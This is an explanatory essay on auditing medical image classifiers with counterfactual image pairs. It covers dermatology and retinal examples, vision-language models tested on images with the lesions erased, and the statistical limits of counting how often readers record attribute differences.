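Medical training helps physicians notice the features it covers, but it can also draw their attention away from others. Dermatologists learn to study the lesion, so they may overlook a change in the skin around it, such as a few brown spots that have appeared beside a mole. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that current dogma can also keep experts from proposing new biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease.

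It is hard to name what differs between two versions of an image. If one version of a photograph is pinker, the cause could be redness of the skin or a tint from the lighting or camera. Redness usually surrounds the lesion or follows small blood vessels, whereas a tint also colours hairs, reflections and the white parts of a ruler. A dermatologist can check for these signs, but there is little to check in a close-up that shows only skin.

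The same ambiguity arises when auditors group the notes. Suppose three notes read "pinker background", "redness around lesion" and "warmer colours". One auditor could group all three by appearance, which keeps guesses about causes out of the data. Another could separate "redness around lesion" from the other two, which suggest lighting, and this would be more useful to a developer. Both choices are defensible, but the broader group could make a classifier's response to a camera effect look like a response to inflamed skin.

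Dermatologists can easily tell that a blue-white veil is relevant to melanoma and a ruler is not. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are harder to judge because the established guidelines don't mention them. A dermatologist may dismiss a real sign of disease because it is unfamiliar, or approve a shortcut because it seems plausible.

Violet ink is an example of a feature that physicians can help trace to its source. A dermatologist knows that surgeons mark lesions they plan to remove, so ink may be more common on suspicious lesions in a training collection. DeGrave recounts that researchers discovered one classifier's response to the ink by comparing its outputs before and after they applied ink to patients' skin. To find out how the classifier learned this response, researchers would need to check how often ink appears on melanomas and on moles in the training images.

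### Telling sex from a retinal photograph

Physicians sometimes cannot notice the relevant feature. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists normally can't do. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.97 with a network trained on about 1.8 million images. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021).

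Several attempts to explain this ability have identified where male and female retinas may differ, but not how they look different. In Poplin's study, saliency maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78 percent of samples and the blood vessels in 71 percent. Korot and colleagues found that accuracy was 85.4 percent in healthy eyes but 69.4 percent in eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision, so the fovea probably contains some of the information. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that the highlighted regions differ between men and women with diabetic eye disease.

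Yamashita and colleagues instead measured about 40 properties that clinicians already knew how to define. Using the properties that differed between the sexes, they identified sex correctly for 77.9 percent of eyes. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, object that the analysis did not correct for testing so many properties. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about two of 40 irrelevant properties would appear to differ by chance. They add that a network might not use the features that people chose from clinical knowledge.

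Delavari and colleagues took their ideas from a network they had trained on photographs of healthy eyes. They used a program that alters an image to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. According to *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the study, the tubes appeared even when the program started from random noise.

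The team turned these impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine passed a test on 100 new photographs, and five of those passed again on another 400. Men's retinas had:

- a greater total length of blood vessels
- more vessel branches
- more nodes in the vessel network, such as the points where vessels fork
- more of the upper quarter nearest the temple covered by vessels
- a darker area around the optic disc

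The second test was essential because it found much smaller differences. The number of branches differed between the sexes by 1.07 standard deviations in the first test but only 0.27 in the second, where men averaged 351 and women 335. The largest confirmed difference, in the number of nodes, was 0.30 standard deviations. If the counts follow bell curves, someone who always chose the retina with more nodes would identify the man in only about 58 percent of male–female pairs.

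The team then tested whether people could learn the task. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images tried to pick the male eye from pairs of photographs. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6 percent of the time and the others 52.0 percent, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of explanation and practice, their scores rose to 65.9 and 66.2 percent.

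These scores are directly comparable with the network's AUC, since both are based on male–female pairs. The network's AUC was 0.73 on one test set and 0.66 on another, so people came close to matching this rather weak network. But their practice included 50 pairs with the correct answers shown, and no group practised without the explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from unnamed features that participants learned to recognise.

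The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sexing day-old chicks, which takes professionals years to learn. Once researchers had described the distinguishing feature, beginners quickly matched the professionals. Finding and describing a feature may therefore be much harder than recognising it afterwards. If this also holds for counterfactual pairs, people without medical training could notice some of the differences, leaving physicians more time to judge their relevance.

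The difference between 0.73 and 0.97 is still large, and the five features probably explain little of what the best networks use. The team's hypotheses about the macula, the area around the fovea, covered only its blood vessels, and none of them passed the second test. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study of residents of Kumejima in Japan, still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive. The results from the 500 test photographs show only that the sexes differ in the five features. To find out how much a network relies on them, researchers would have to alter the vessels in real photographs and measure how its output changes.

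DeGrave suggests that people might be able to learn to recognize the remaining features, or that the features might be as invisible to humans as the changes in an adversarial example. An audit could not distinguish these possibilities, because readers would record nothing in either case. Auditors could at least count the image pairs in which the classifier's output changed greatly but no reader recorded a difference. Many such pairs would suggest that the list of attributes is incomplete.

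### Open notes and fixed vocabularies

Auditors can give readers a fixed vocabulary at the start instead of grouping their notes afterwards. This makes records easier to compare across readers and studies, and a checklist can require a yes or no for each feature. But a fixed list has no entry for an unexpected feature, so the melanoma team began with free text.

Developers can also build a medical vocabulary into a classifier's explanations. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, did this for a system that distinguishes melanomas from moles. They were concerned about how dermatologists interpret saliency maps, which are less specific than named features. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted region may assume that the classifier used it, even if the region also contains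 a ruler or surgical ink.

The system's explanations agreed closely with those of dermatologists. They also increased dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with conventional AI support. These results are useful for a diagnostic aid, but they are weak evidence about whether the system relies on shortcuts. Explanations can increase trust without being correct, and a system limited to dermatological terms will give dermatological reasons whatever else affects its output. For example, a classifier that reports an atypical pigment network might partly be responding to something else that often appears in the same photographs.

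Open notes are a better start for an audit because they leave room for reasons that no dermatologist would give. In the melanoma audit, however, the two readers soon shared a list of terms. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* describes a way to keep the naming independent for longer. A model sorted retinal scans into groups without clinical labels. Two teams, each with a senior and a junior ophthalmologist, looked at ten random scans from each group and separately named up to three features that most of the scans shared.

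The specialists could name signs of disease, such as large drusen (deposits beneath the retina), and technical problems, such as poor image quality. If both teams choose the same name without consulting each other, that name is less likely to be one team's idiosyncrasy. But the specialists answered in clinical terms, so they could still label a pattern that has no clinical name with the nearest familiar term.

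### Sun damage as a clue for physicians

Audits can also teach physicians something. In the best example from skin images, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) started with a saliency map to investigate why a neural network was better than human experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses. These are patches of sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer.

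Tschandl and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to compare how strongly the background and the lesion were highlighted. The ratio of background to lesion averaged 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis and 0.32 for other predictions. The maps showed only a location. The dermatologists explained that long-term ultraviolet damage causes actinic keratoses, so this damage is always present in the surrounding skin. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that people miss this clue because they are used to concentrating on the lesion.

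The researchers tested the idea on 189 fourth-year medical students. After a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy, the students diagnosed 25 images, six of which showed actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and they repeated the test.

| | Before the clue | After the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Actinic keratoses diagnosed correctly | 32.5% | 47.3% |
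| All images diagnosed correctly | 55.2% | 59.1% |

On average, each student got about one more image right, and nearly all of that improvement came from the actinic keratoses. Students who hear about one diagnosis may choose it more often, which would have caused more mistakes on the other 19 images, but the overall score still rose. The evidence is limited because the students saw the same images twice and the study describes no control group that repeated the test without the clue. A second test with new images would show whether the students could apply the clue to them.

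The experiment tested whether sun damage helps people diagnose the disease, not whether the network uses it. The network might have responded to something else in the background. Sun damage can still be worth teaching as a clue, because its value to a physician depends on its connection with the disease.

This is also relevant to the brown spots in the melanoma audit. A feature outside the lesion isn't necessarily a shortcut, and auditors who call it one too early could discard useful medical knowledge. But the students learned a clue for actinic keratosis, so their results don't show that sun damage helps distinguish melanomas from moles.

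### Vision-language models as readers

In the melanoma audit, describing the pairs took each dermatologist about 24 hours. Vision-language models could do this much faster, and they can already name some features in single images. In *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, four such models wrote reports on 396 retinal scans and stated whether each of ten signs of age-related macular degeneration was present. The researchers scored the answers against labels from junior ophthalmologists, so the test measures how well a model reproduces human labels for known signs. It can't show whether a model would notice something the ophthalmologists missed.

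A more basic concern is whether a model's answer depends on what is visible in the image. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues tested this in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026). They tested nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 219 images with lesions. The images included colonoscopy frames, chest radiographs, breast ultrasounds and brain scans, but no skin photographs. An editing program filled in each lesion to match its surroundings. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. They then asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contained a polyp.

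The models answered correctly for 82.9 to 88.8 percent of the images that still had their lesions. But they also reported the finding in 41.1 to 61.6 percent of the images from which the team had erased it. The researchers summarise this with the evidence sensitivity gap:

ESG = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit)

"Denied" means the model answered "absent" or referred the case without deciding. A model whose answers always matched whether the lesion was present would score 1, and one that always gave the same answer would score 0. The nine models scored between 0.269 and 0.470.

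Some erasures were imperfect. Specialists who did not know which images the team had edited examined 36 erased images and accepted 20 as free of the finding. The models still reported the finding in 43.3 percent of their answers on those 20 (confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1 percent), so leftover traces of the lesion don't fully explain the result, although 20 images is a small sample. The models also reported erased polyps less often when the question mentioned polyps (26.9 percent) than when it asked about abnormalities in general (52.4 percent). Some answers to the general question may have been correct, because another abnormality could have remained in the image.

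When the team replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones, none of the nine models returned a finding, and all of them returned a request for a better image. This shows that the "yes" answers to the erased images depended on something in those images, perhaps the surrounding tissue or a medical instrument, and not on the question alone.

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, found a cruder problem in four much smaller open models. The models answered 56.3 to 63.3 percent of 400 medical questions correctly with the images, and 34.5 to 54.8 percent without them. When the researchers cut each image into patches and shuffled them, the models gave the same answer for 50 to 70 percent of the questions, though some agreement is inevitable when a question has only a few possible answers. These results are also a poor guide to the newest commercial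 models. In the other study, those models refused to report findings on grey images when they could ask for a better image.

Special training may help, but its benefit is easy to overestimate. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with and without erased lesions. In the main test, it reported only 9.6 percent of the erased lesions as present. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, it did no better than the model they had started from. Each pair came from one patient, with a polyp visible in only one frame. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did better on frames from a new hospital.

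None of these tests required a model to compare two images and list the differences, which an audit requires. A model that relies on expectation could write "darker pigment" for every pair of mole images and often be right. A fair test would give models and dermatologists the same pairs in random order, without the classifier's scores. Some pairs would contain one known edit and others would be identical, so researchers could count missed and invented changes. Pairs with an unusual edit, such as lighter pigment in an otherwise suspicious lesion, would be especially useful.

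For now, it would be safer to have the model suggest attributes and a physician check them, but wrong suggestions can mislead the physician. Tschandl and colleagues gave 155 readers, most of them physicians, diagnostic suggestions from a classifier. Unaltered suggestions raised the readers' median accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. When the team altered the suggestions to favour a random wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell by 6.3 points, and even experts did worse. A dermatologist who reads a model's list first may likewise confirm a change that isn't there. Writing their own notes before seeing the list would reduce this risk, and the model could still point out something they had missed.

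## What the frequency of an attribute difference measures

The main results of the melanoma audit are the percentages of image pairs in which readers noted a given difference. Readers recorded pinker skin in 42 percent of the dermoscopic pairs for SIIM-ISIC, for example, and darker pigmentation in more than half of the pairs for every classifier. A higher percentage does not necessarily mean that an attribute has a stronger influence on the classifier, because each note also depends on the photograph, the generator and the reader.

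### From a change in the image to a record

Before a reader can correctly record a difference, the photograph must allow the attribute to change, the generator must change it, and the reader must notice. Readers also sometimes record differences that aren't there. For one attribute and one classifier, the frequency f is:

f = r · g · d + (1 − r · g) · e

Here r is the share of images in which the attribute can change, g is the share of those images in which the generator changes it, and d is the share of these changes that the reader records. The last term adds the false records, and e is the share of unchanged pairs in which the reader records a change.

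The classifier's sensitivity has no separate term but affects g, because the generator learns during training which changes alter the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues list much the same influences on frequency: the share of the dataset to which the attribute is relevant, the generator's tendencies, and the sensitivities of the classifier and the readers.

An invented example shows how different situations can produce the same frequency. It leaves out false records.

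| Attribute | Can change (r) | Generator changes it (g) | Reader records it (d) | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler markings | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Pink tint | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Only 30 percent of these photographs contain a ruler, but the generator alters nearly every one. It changes the tint in half of all photographs, and the reader misses half of those changes. The frequencies don't distinguish these two results, although the first should worry a clinic that photographs every lesion beside a ruler and the second should worry anyone with an unusual camera.

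Readers can notice an attribute difference less often when the classifier is more sensitive to that attribute. If a faint tint is enough to change the classifier's output, the generator doesn't have to add a strong one, and readers are more likely to miss a faint tint.

### Strong changes and cheap changes

Even g does not measure sensitivity alone, because the generator is also trained to meet other objectives. In a second invented example, each unit of change in attribute A raises the classifier's log-odds of malignancy by 2 and adds 10 to the generator's loss. Each unit of change in attribute B raises the log-odds by 0.5 and adds 1 to the loss. The changes add to the loss perhaps because they make the image look less realistic or harder to convert back.

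Suppose the generator has to raise the log-odds by 4, which takes a probability from about 0.12 to 0.88. It could change A by 2 units, with a penalty of 20, or B by 8 units, with a penalty of 8. A generator that minimises the penalty changes only B. Readers then find a difference in B in every pair and a difference in A in none, although a unit of A raises the log-odds four times as much as a unit of B.

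The outcome also depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the change. If it grows with the square, so that changing A by a units and B by b units gives a penalty of 10a² + b², the penalty is minimized by changing A by about 1.2 units and B by about 3.1. Both attributes then differ in every pair, so their equal frequencies do not reflect the fourfold difference in strength.

The size of a "unit" is a choice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) makes this point about loan decisions, where a lender's explanation may depend on how it scales the features. Pigmentation and hair have no natural common scale either.

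In the melanoma audit, the generator's loss set the penalty for each kind of image change. A tint over the whole photograph probably adds little to the loss, since it looks realistic and is easy to undo, while a new outline for the lesion probably adds a lot. The team chose the weight on reconstruction by eye, and a different weight could have changed the order of the attributes even with the same classifier.

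### A test with known effects

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared what a classifier used with what its counterfactual images changed. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ mainly in whether one pair of legs sits further in or out. In the training images, the animal's colour and block shape also correlated with its type, but the background colour did not. Because they could redraw any picture with a single attribute changed, they could measure each attribute's effect on the classifier.

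The counterfactual images came from an invertible neural network, whose internal features can be converted exactly back into an image. A second network then measured how much each attribute had changed, and 62 participants judged which attributes were relevant to the classifier.

| Attribute | Predictions that flipped when it alone changed | Average change in counterfactual images (scale of about 0 to 1) | Participants who judged it correctly |
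|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.662 | 100% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.440 | 82% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.624 | 90% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.045 | 79% |

Leg position ranked first on every measure, but the order of colour and shape varied. The classifier relied more on colour than on shape, while the counterfactual images changed shape more than colour. The training data probably explain this. Animals with clearly extended legs mostly had rounder blocks, so moving the legs tended to change the shape too. Colour was linked to the type of animal only where the leg position was ambiguous. More participants judged shape correctly than colour, but the difference was about five people and could be chance.

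The background hardly changed, yet about a fifth of participants judged it relevant. Another 71 participants saw only real images, sorted by the classifier's output. In this group, 96 percent correctly dismissed the background, but only 59 percent recognised that colour mattered. Counterfactual images therefore helped participants notice the subtle influence of colour, but also made them more likely to think the background mattered. Overall accuracy was similar, at 84.5 percent with counterfactual images and 80.8 percent without.

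*Two4Two* (2021), an earlier study with 30 participants, found that only 43 percent noticed one planted influence and 47 percent the other, while 10 and 17 percent wrongly accepted two irrelevant ones. These participants also judged a whole classifier from sorted images, so the figures can't serve as estimates of d and e in an audit of image pairs, but they do suggest that neither kind of error is rare.

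Sixt and colleagues also found that the number of flipped predictions alone can mislead, and that a consistent direction of change in the output was a better sign that the model really used an attribute. Bending the animal's body, which had no link to its type, flipped 3.6 percent of predictions, nearly as many as changing the block shape did. But changes in colour accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the output's response and changes in shape for 31 percent, while bending accounted for essentially none, because it pushed the output up as often as down.

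### Pinkness in SIIM-ISIC and DeepDerm

In the melanoma audit, readers recorded a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, but when the team shifted the tint of real photographs, DeepDerm's output changed the most, by an average of 0.17. DeGrave cautions that the "magnitudes are not directly comparable", since sensitivity is only one influence on how often readers record a difference.

SIIM-ISIC's design may explain this. It averages its predictions over eight flipped and rotated copies of each image, and DeGrave suspected that this makes the classifier less sensitive to subtle variations. If so, its generator may have needed stronger tints, which readers would notice more easily. Nobody has tested this, but the team could by measuring the colour difference in every pair for both classifiers.

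The mismatch is suggestive but not conclusive. The 0.17 is the largest change across all the tints the team tried, not the effect of pink alone. A change in probability also depends on the starting probability, so if SIIM-ISIC gave most images an output near zero, even a strong response to colour would look small. Reporting the results in log-odds would make the comparison fairer.

When presenting the results, DeGrave says that frequency gives "an approximate idea of the extent of the effect", but when discussing limitations, DeGrave concludes that "granular comparisons of the 'extent' of an attribute's effect are likely not meaningful". The evidence favours the second, more cautious statement.

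### Why readers agreed on direction but not on frequency

Both dermatologists examined the same pairs, so r and g were identical for them. Any difference between the frequencies they reported must come from what they noticed, what they recorded by mistake, or how they named what they saw. DeGrave found that the dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it differed.

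Arithmetic can explain this pattern. Suppose one reader records pinker skin in the malignant version of 40 pairs and in the benign version of 10. A second reader who notices half as many changes would record 20 and 5, which halves the frequency but keeps the ratio at four to one. False records lower the ratio. If the second reader also makes five mistakes in each direction, the counts become 25 and 10. The ratio is then 2.5 to one, much closer to the two-to-one limit that the team used to decide whether an attribute had a predominant direction.

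Auditors could also use the overlap between readers to estimate how many changes both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose reader A records a change in 40 pairs, reader B records it in 20, and 16 of those pairs are the same. Reader A found 16 of B's 20, which suggests that A notices about 80 percent of changes. By the same reasoning, B notices about 40 percent. The estimated number of changed pairs is:

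40 × 20 / 16 = 50

Together the readers recorded 44 different pairs, so they probably missed about six. This estimate assumes that no records are false and that the readers notice changes independently. But both readers are more likely to notice obvious changes, so the number missed would probably be higher.

### What chance alone can produce

Even a perfect reader sees only a sample of lesions. If one reader records an attribute in 42 of 100 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 33 to 52 percent. If the same reader records it in 30 of 100 pairs for another classifier, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so a gap of 12 percentage points could be due to chance. Comparing the two classifiers lesion by lesion might be more precise, because the team used the same lesions for all five classifiers.

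Adding a second reader helps less than adding new lesions. Two readers who judge the same 100 pairs produce 200 readings, but treating those readings as independent would make the interval too narrow because both readers see the same photographs.

Chance matters for direction too. A split of 10 to 4 meets the team's rule, because 10 is more than twice 4. But if each record were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.18). The rule becomes more reliable as the number of records grows:

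| Records of the attribute | Chance of a "predominant" direction when there is none |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 14 | 18% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 60 | Under 1% |

Testing many attributes also makes chance results more likely. The team's lists had 45 attributes for dermoscopic images and 67 for clinical photographs, which makes 560 combinations across five classifiers. If none of them had a real direction and an auditor tested each at the usual 5 percent level, about 28 could pass by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.009 percent. A split of 30 to 5 still passes, but a split of 10 to 4 is far from passing.

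Selection also inflates the leading frequencies. Chance has likely raised the frequency of an attribute near the top of a long list, so that frequency would probably fall somewhat in a new set of images. This matters less for darker pigmentation, which ranked first for all five classifiers in both image collections, than for attributes that barely reached a single classifier's top ten.

### What counts leave out

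More images and more readers would reduce these errors, but the counts still wouldn't show whether an attribute affects the classifier's output. A passenger attribute can appear in every pair and have no effect. In the red-dot experiment, the original generator changed a dot that the classifier had probably never learned to use. More pairs from that generator would only have made the false finding look more certain.

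Counts also can't show how attributes combine, as DeGrave acknowledges. For example, two invented classifiers both respond to dark pigment and to the number of colours in a lesion. The figures are increases in the log-odds of malignancy.

| Edit | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment only | 2 | 0 |
| More colours only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The first classifier adds the two effects, while the second responds only when both attributes are present. A generator that always changes both attributes together would produce the same counts for both classifiers. To detect the difference, an auditor has to also make each edit separately and subtract the two single effects from the joint effect. The result, called the interaction, is 0 for the first classifier and 4 for the second. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) evaluates sets of features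 instead of single features for this reason.

The audit can also miss features that seldom appear in the images, such as surgical sutures, an example DeGrave gives. The audit used 92 clinical photographs. If a feature appears in 1 percent of photographs, a random sample of that size has about a 40 percent chance of not including it. If the feature appears in one of the 92 and the generator can only remove it, the frequency of that attribute difference can't exceed about 1 percent, even if the feature always reverses the diagnosis.

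The generators' difficulty with changing shapes can also hide common features. Readers sometimes recorded lesion size, which appears on both lists, so the generators evidently could make a lesion look larger or smaller. But a low count for size may reflect this difficulty, so it does not establish that the classifier ignores size. Dermatologists use size, so missing the classifier's use of it would be a serious gap in an audit of whether the classifier follows medical guidelines.

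### Counting changed features in tabular data

Researchers have had the same problem with classifiers that use tables of named values, such as a patient's age and blood glucose. A program can identify exactly which features changed in a table, so d is 1 and there are no false records. The counts can still be misleading, so better readers alone would not solve the problem.

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, proposed counting how often each feature changes as a measure of its importance. For an original case x, their program searches for the closest case c with a different prediction:

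minimise distance(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

The program starts with random cases on the other side of the decision, then repeatedly mixes and alters the closest ones. In a test on a neural network that predicted diabetes risk from eight features of 768 people, it changed body mass index (BMI) and glucose most often. The resulting ranking of features resembled one from XGBoost, which builds decision trees. This agreement suggests that BMI and glucose carry information about diabetes, but it is weaker evidence about the neural network because XGBoost builds a separate model.

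The same paper shows how easily the counts can change, even when the neural network stays the same. For one person, the unrestricted search lowered BMI from 35.3 to 10.1, which is not feasible. When Sharma and colleagues limited the values the search could use, it lowered glucose from 115 to 71 instead. For another person, the unrestricted search raised age from 34 to 44, while the limited search lowered glucose from 168 to 89.

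Other researchers object to using distance as the only criterion. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) points out that CERTIFAI's search doesn't consider how many features change. It may therefore change several features slightly, and a simple count treats each small change the same as a large one. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) argues that such methods in effect draw cases from a ball around the original rather than from the real data, and so give unrepresentative explanations. In the melanoma audit, the discriminator pushed the images towards realism, but this can introduce passenger attributes.

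Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, also score a feature by the share of counterfactual cases that change it. One of their own examples illustrates the difficulty. A classifier returns 1 when

0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5

and both features start at 1, which gives a total of 0.55. Lowering x₁ by 0.12 reverses the answer, and so does lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.49. The first feature has 4.5 times the weight, but a search that looks for varied solutions may find both changes and count each feature once.

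The effect was large in a set of German credit records with 20 features. Mothilal and colleagues compared their counts of how often each feature changed with the rankings from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one case. With a search designed to produce varied cases, the two features that changed most often were those LIME ranked 13th and 18th, and they came top for 98 percent of the people tested. With a different search, the top feature was the one LIME ranked 16th. LIME's ranking is not the truth either, but both searches used the same classifier, so the difference between their counts must come from the search methods.

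### Necessity and sufficiency

Two other measures ask what happens to the prediction when a single feature changes. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, define them for a feature X with values x and x′ and a decision that is either o or o′:

necessity = P( decision would be o′ if X were x′ | X = x, decision = o )

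sufficiency = P( decision would be o if X were x | X = x′, decision = o′ )

In an example using loan applications, one successful applicant had a necessity score of 53 percent for credit history, meaning there was a 53 percent chance that a worse history would have led to a refusal. An unsuccessful applicant had a sufficiency score of 28 percent for the purpose of the loan, meaning there was a 28 percent chance of approval if the stated purpose had been furniture.

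The measures apply to images if an auditor can change one attribute alone. Suppose a classifier classifies 100 dark lesions as malignant and 100 pale lesions as benign. The auditor lightens the dark lesions, and 60 become benign, so the necessity of dark pigment is 0.60. Darkening the pale lesions makes 20 of them malignant, so its sufficiency is 0.20. Dark pigment is therefore often needed for a malignant result but seldom enough to produce one, a distinction that attribute frequency can't show.

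Galhotra and colleagues also define a combined score, the probability that the decision would be o with x and o′ with x′. In the example, changing only the pigment would change the result for the 60 dark lesions and the 20 pale ones, so the combined score is 80 out of 200, or 0.40.

Mothilal and colleagues use a different definition of sufficiency. A feature is sufficient in their sense if keeping it fixed preserves the prediction whatever happens to the others. They estimate both measures by generating several counterfactual cases for each person:

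necessity = share of attempts that succeed when only feature j may change

sufficiency = share that succeed when every feature may change − share that succeed when j must stay fixed

On the German credit data, none of the three features that LIME or SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) ranked highest had a necessity above 50 percent, and many were below 30 percent. Their sufficiency was close to zero because the program could nearly always reverse the decision by changing other features. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a feature. The classifier may use several features interchangeably, as the COVID-19 classifiers probably did with their redundant shortcuts.

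*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise finds that each measure gives an incomplete answer and that the two complement each other. It also reports that many common explanation methods do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

Both measures require edits that change only the attribute being tested, and such edits are difficult to make for most attributes of a skin lesion. StylEx comes closer to these measures than attribute frequency does because it measures the effect of changing one coordinate at a time, although a coordinate may control more than one visible attribute.

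### What the counts support

The counts are good evidence that an attribute is worth investigating, especially when both readers record it in many pairs. They are also reasonable evidence of its usual direction if there are enough records and the opposite result was realistically possible. Passenger attributes are the main exception, since they can also have a consistent direction.

Ranking attributes by frequency is informative only where the gaps are large. An attribute in 60 percent of pairs probably deserves attention before one in 5 percent, but an attribute in 25 percent has no clear priority over one in 20 percent. Comparing one attribute across classifiers is somewhat safer than comparing different attributes, because the lesions are the same and the readers are looking for the same kind of change. But the generators differ and may change the attribute by different amounts. Comparisons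 between dermoscopic and clinical images are weaker because the photographs differ too.

### How to make the counts more informative

Auditors could measure false records by including pairs with no real change. Two identical images would be too easy to recognise, so it would be better to pair images that two separately trained generators made for the same target output. The melanoma team already had three such generators for Scanoma. These pairs would also reveal differences introduced by the generators themselves. A small number of pairs would give an imprecise estimate. For example, two false records in 20 pairs would give a rate of 10 percent, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 30 percent.

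To measure missed changes, auditors could add edits of known size, such as a faint, a moderate and a strong pink tint. They could then correct the frequency for the reader's errors. If q is the true share of pairs in which the attribute differs, then:

q = (f − e) / (d − e)

Suppose a reader records pinker skin in 42 percent of pairs, and is known to record it in 10 percent of pairs where it doesn't differ. If the reader notices 80 percent of real changes, skin is actually pinker in about 46 percent of pairs. If the reader notices only 50 percent, it is pinker in 80 percent. The same recorded frequency could therefore come from two different generators. The planted changes would have to be about as strong as the generator's own changes, or the correction would introduce a new error.

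A program can measure some attributes without readers. DeGrave calculated the average colour difference in the pairs where readers had marked one image as pinker. Doing the same for every pair would show how often the generator changed the colour and how strong a tint had to be before readers noticed it. Sixt and colleagues trained a neural network to measure attributes in their artificial animals, but they had exact values to train it on. Nobody has such values for the pigment network of a real mole.

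Auditors should also publish each reader's counts, including the overlap, next to the average, which hides any disagreement between the readers.

The most useful addition would be an effect size next to each frequency, for the attributes that auditors can change separately. An attribute that differs often but has almost no effect on the classifier's output is probably a passenger, meaning that it changes along with the attributes the classifier uses. If an attribute has a large effect but a low frequency, it may be rare, hard for the generator to draw or hard for readers to see. Surgical ink could easily be such an attribute, and a developer who looked only at the most frequent attributes would miss it.
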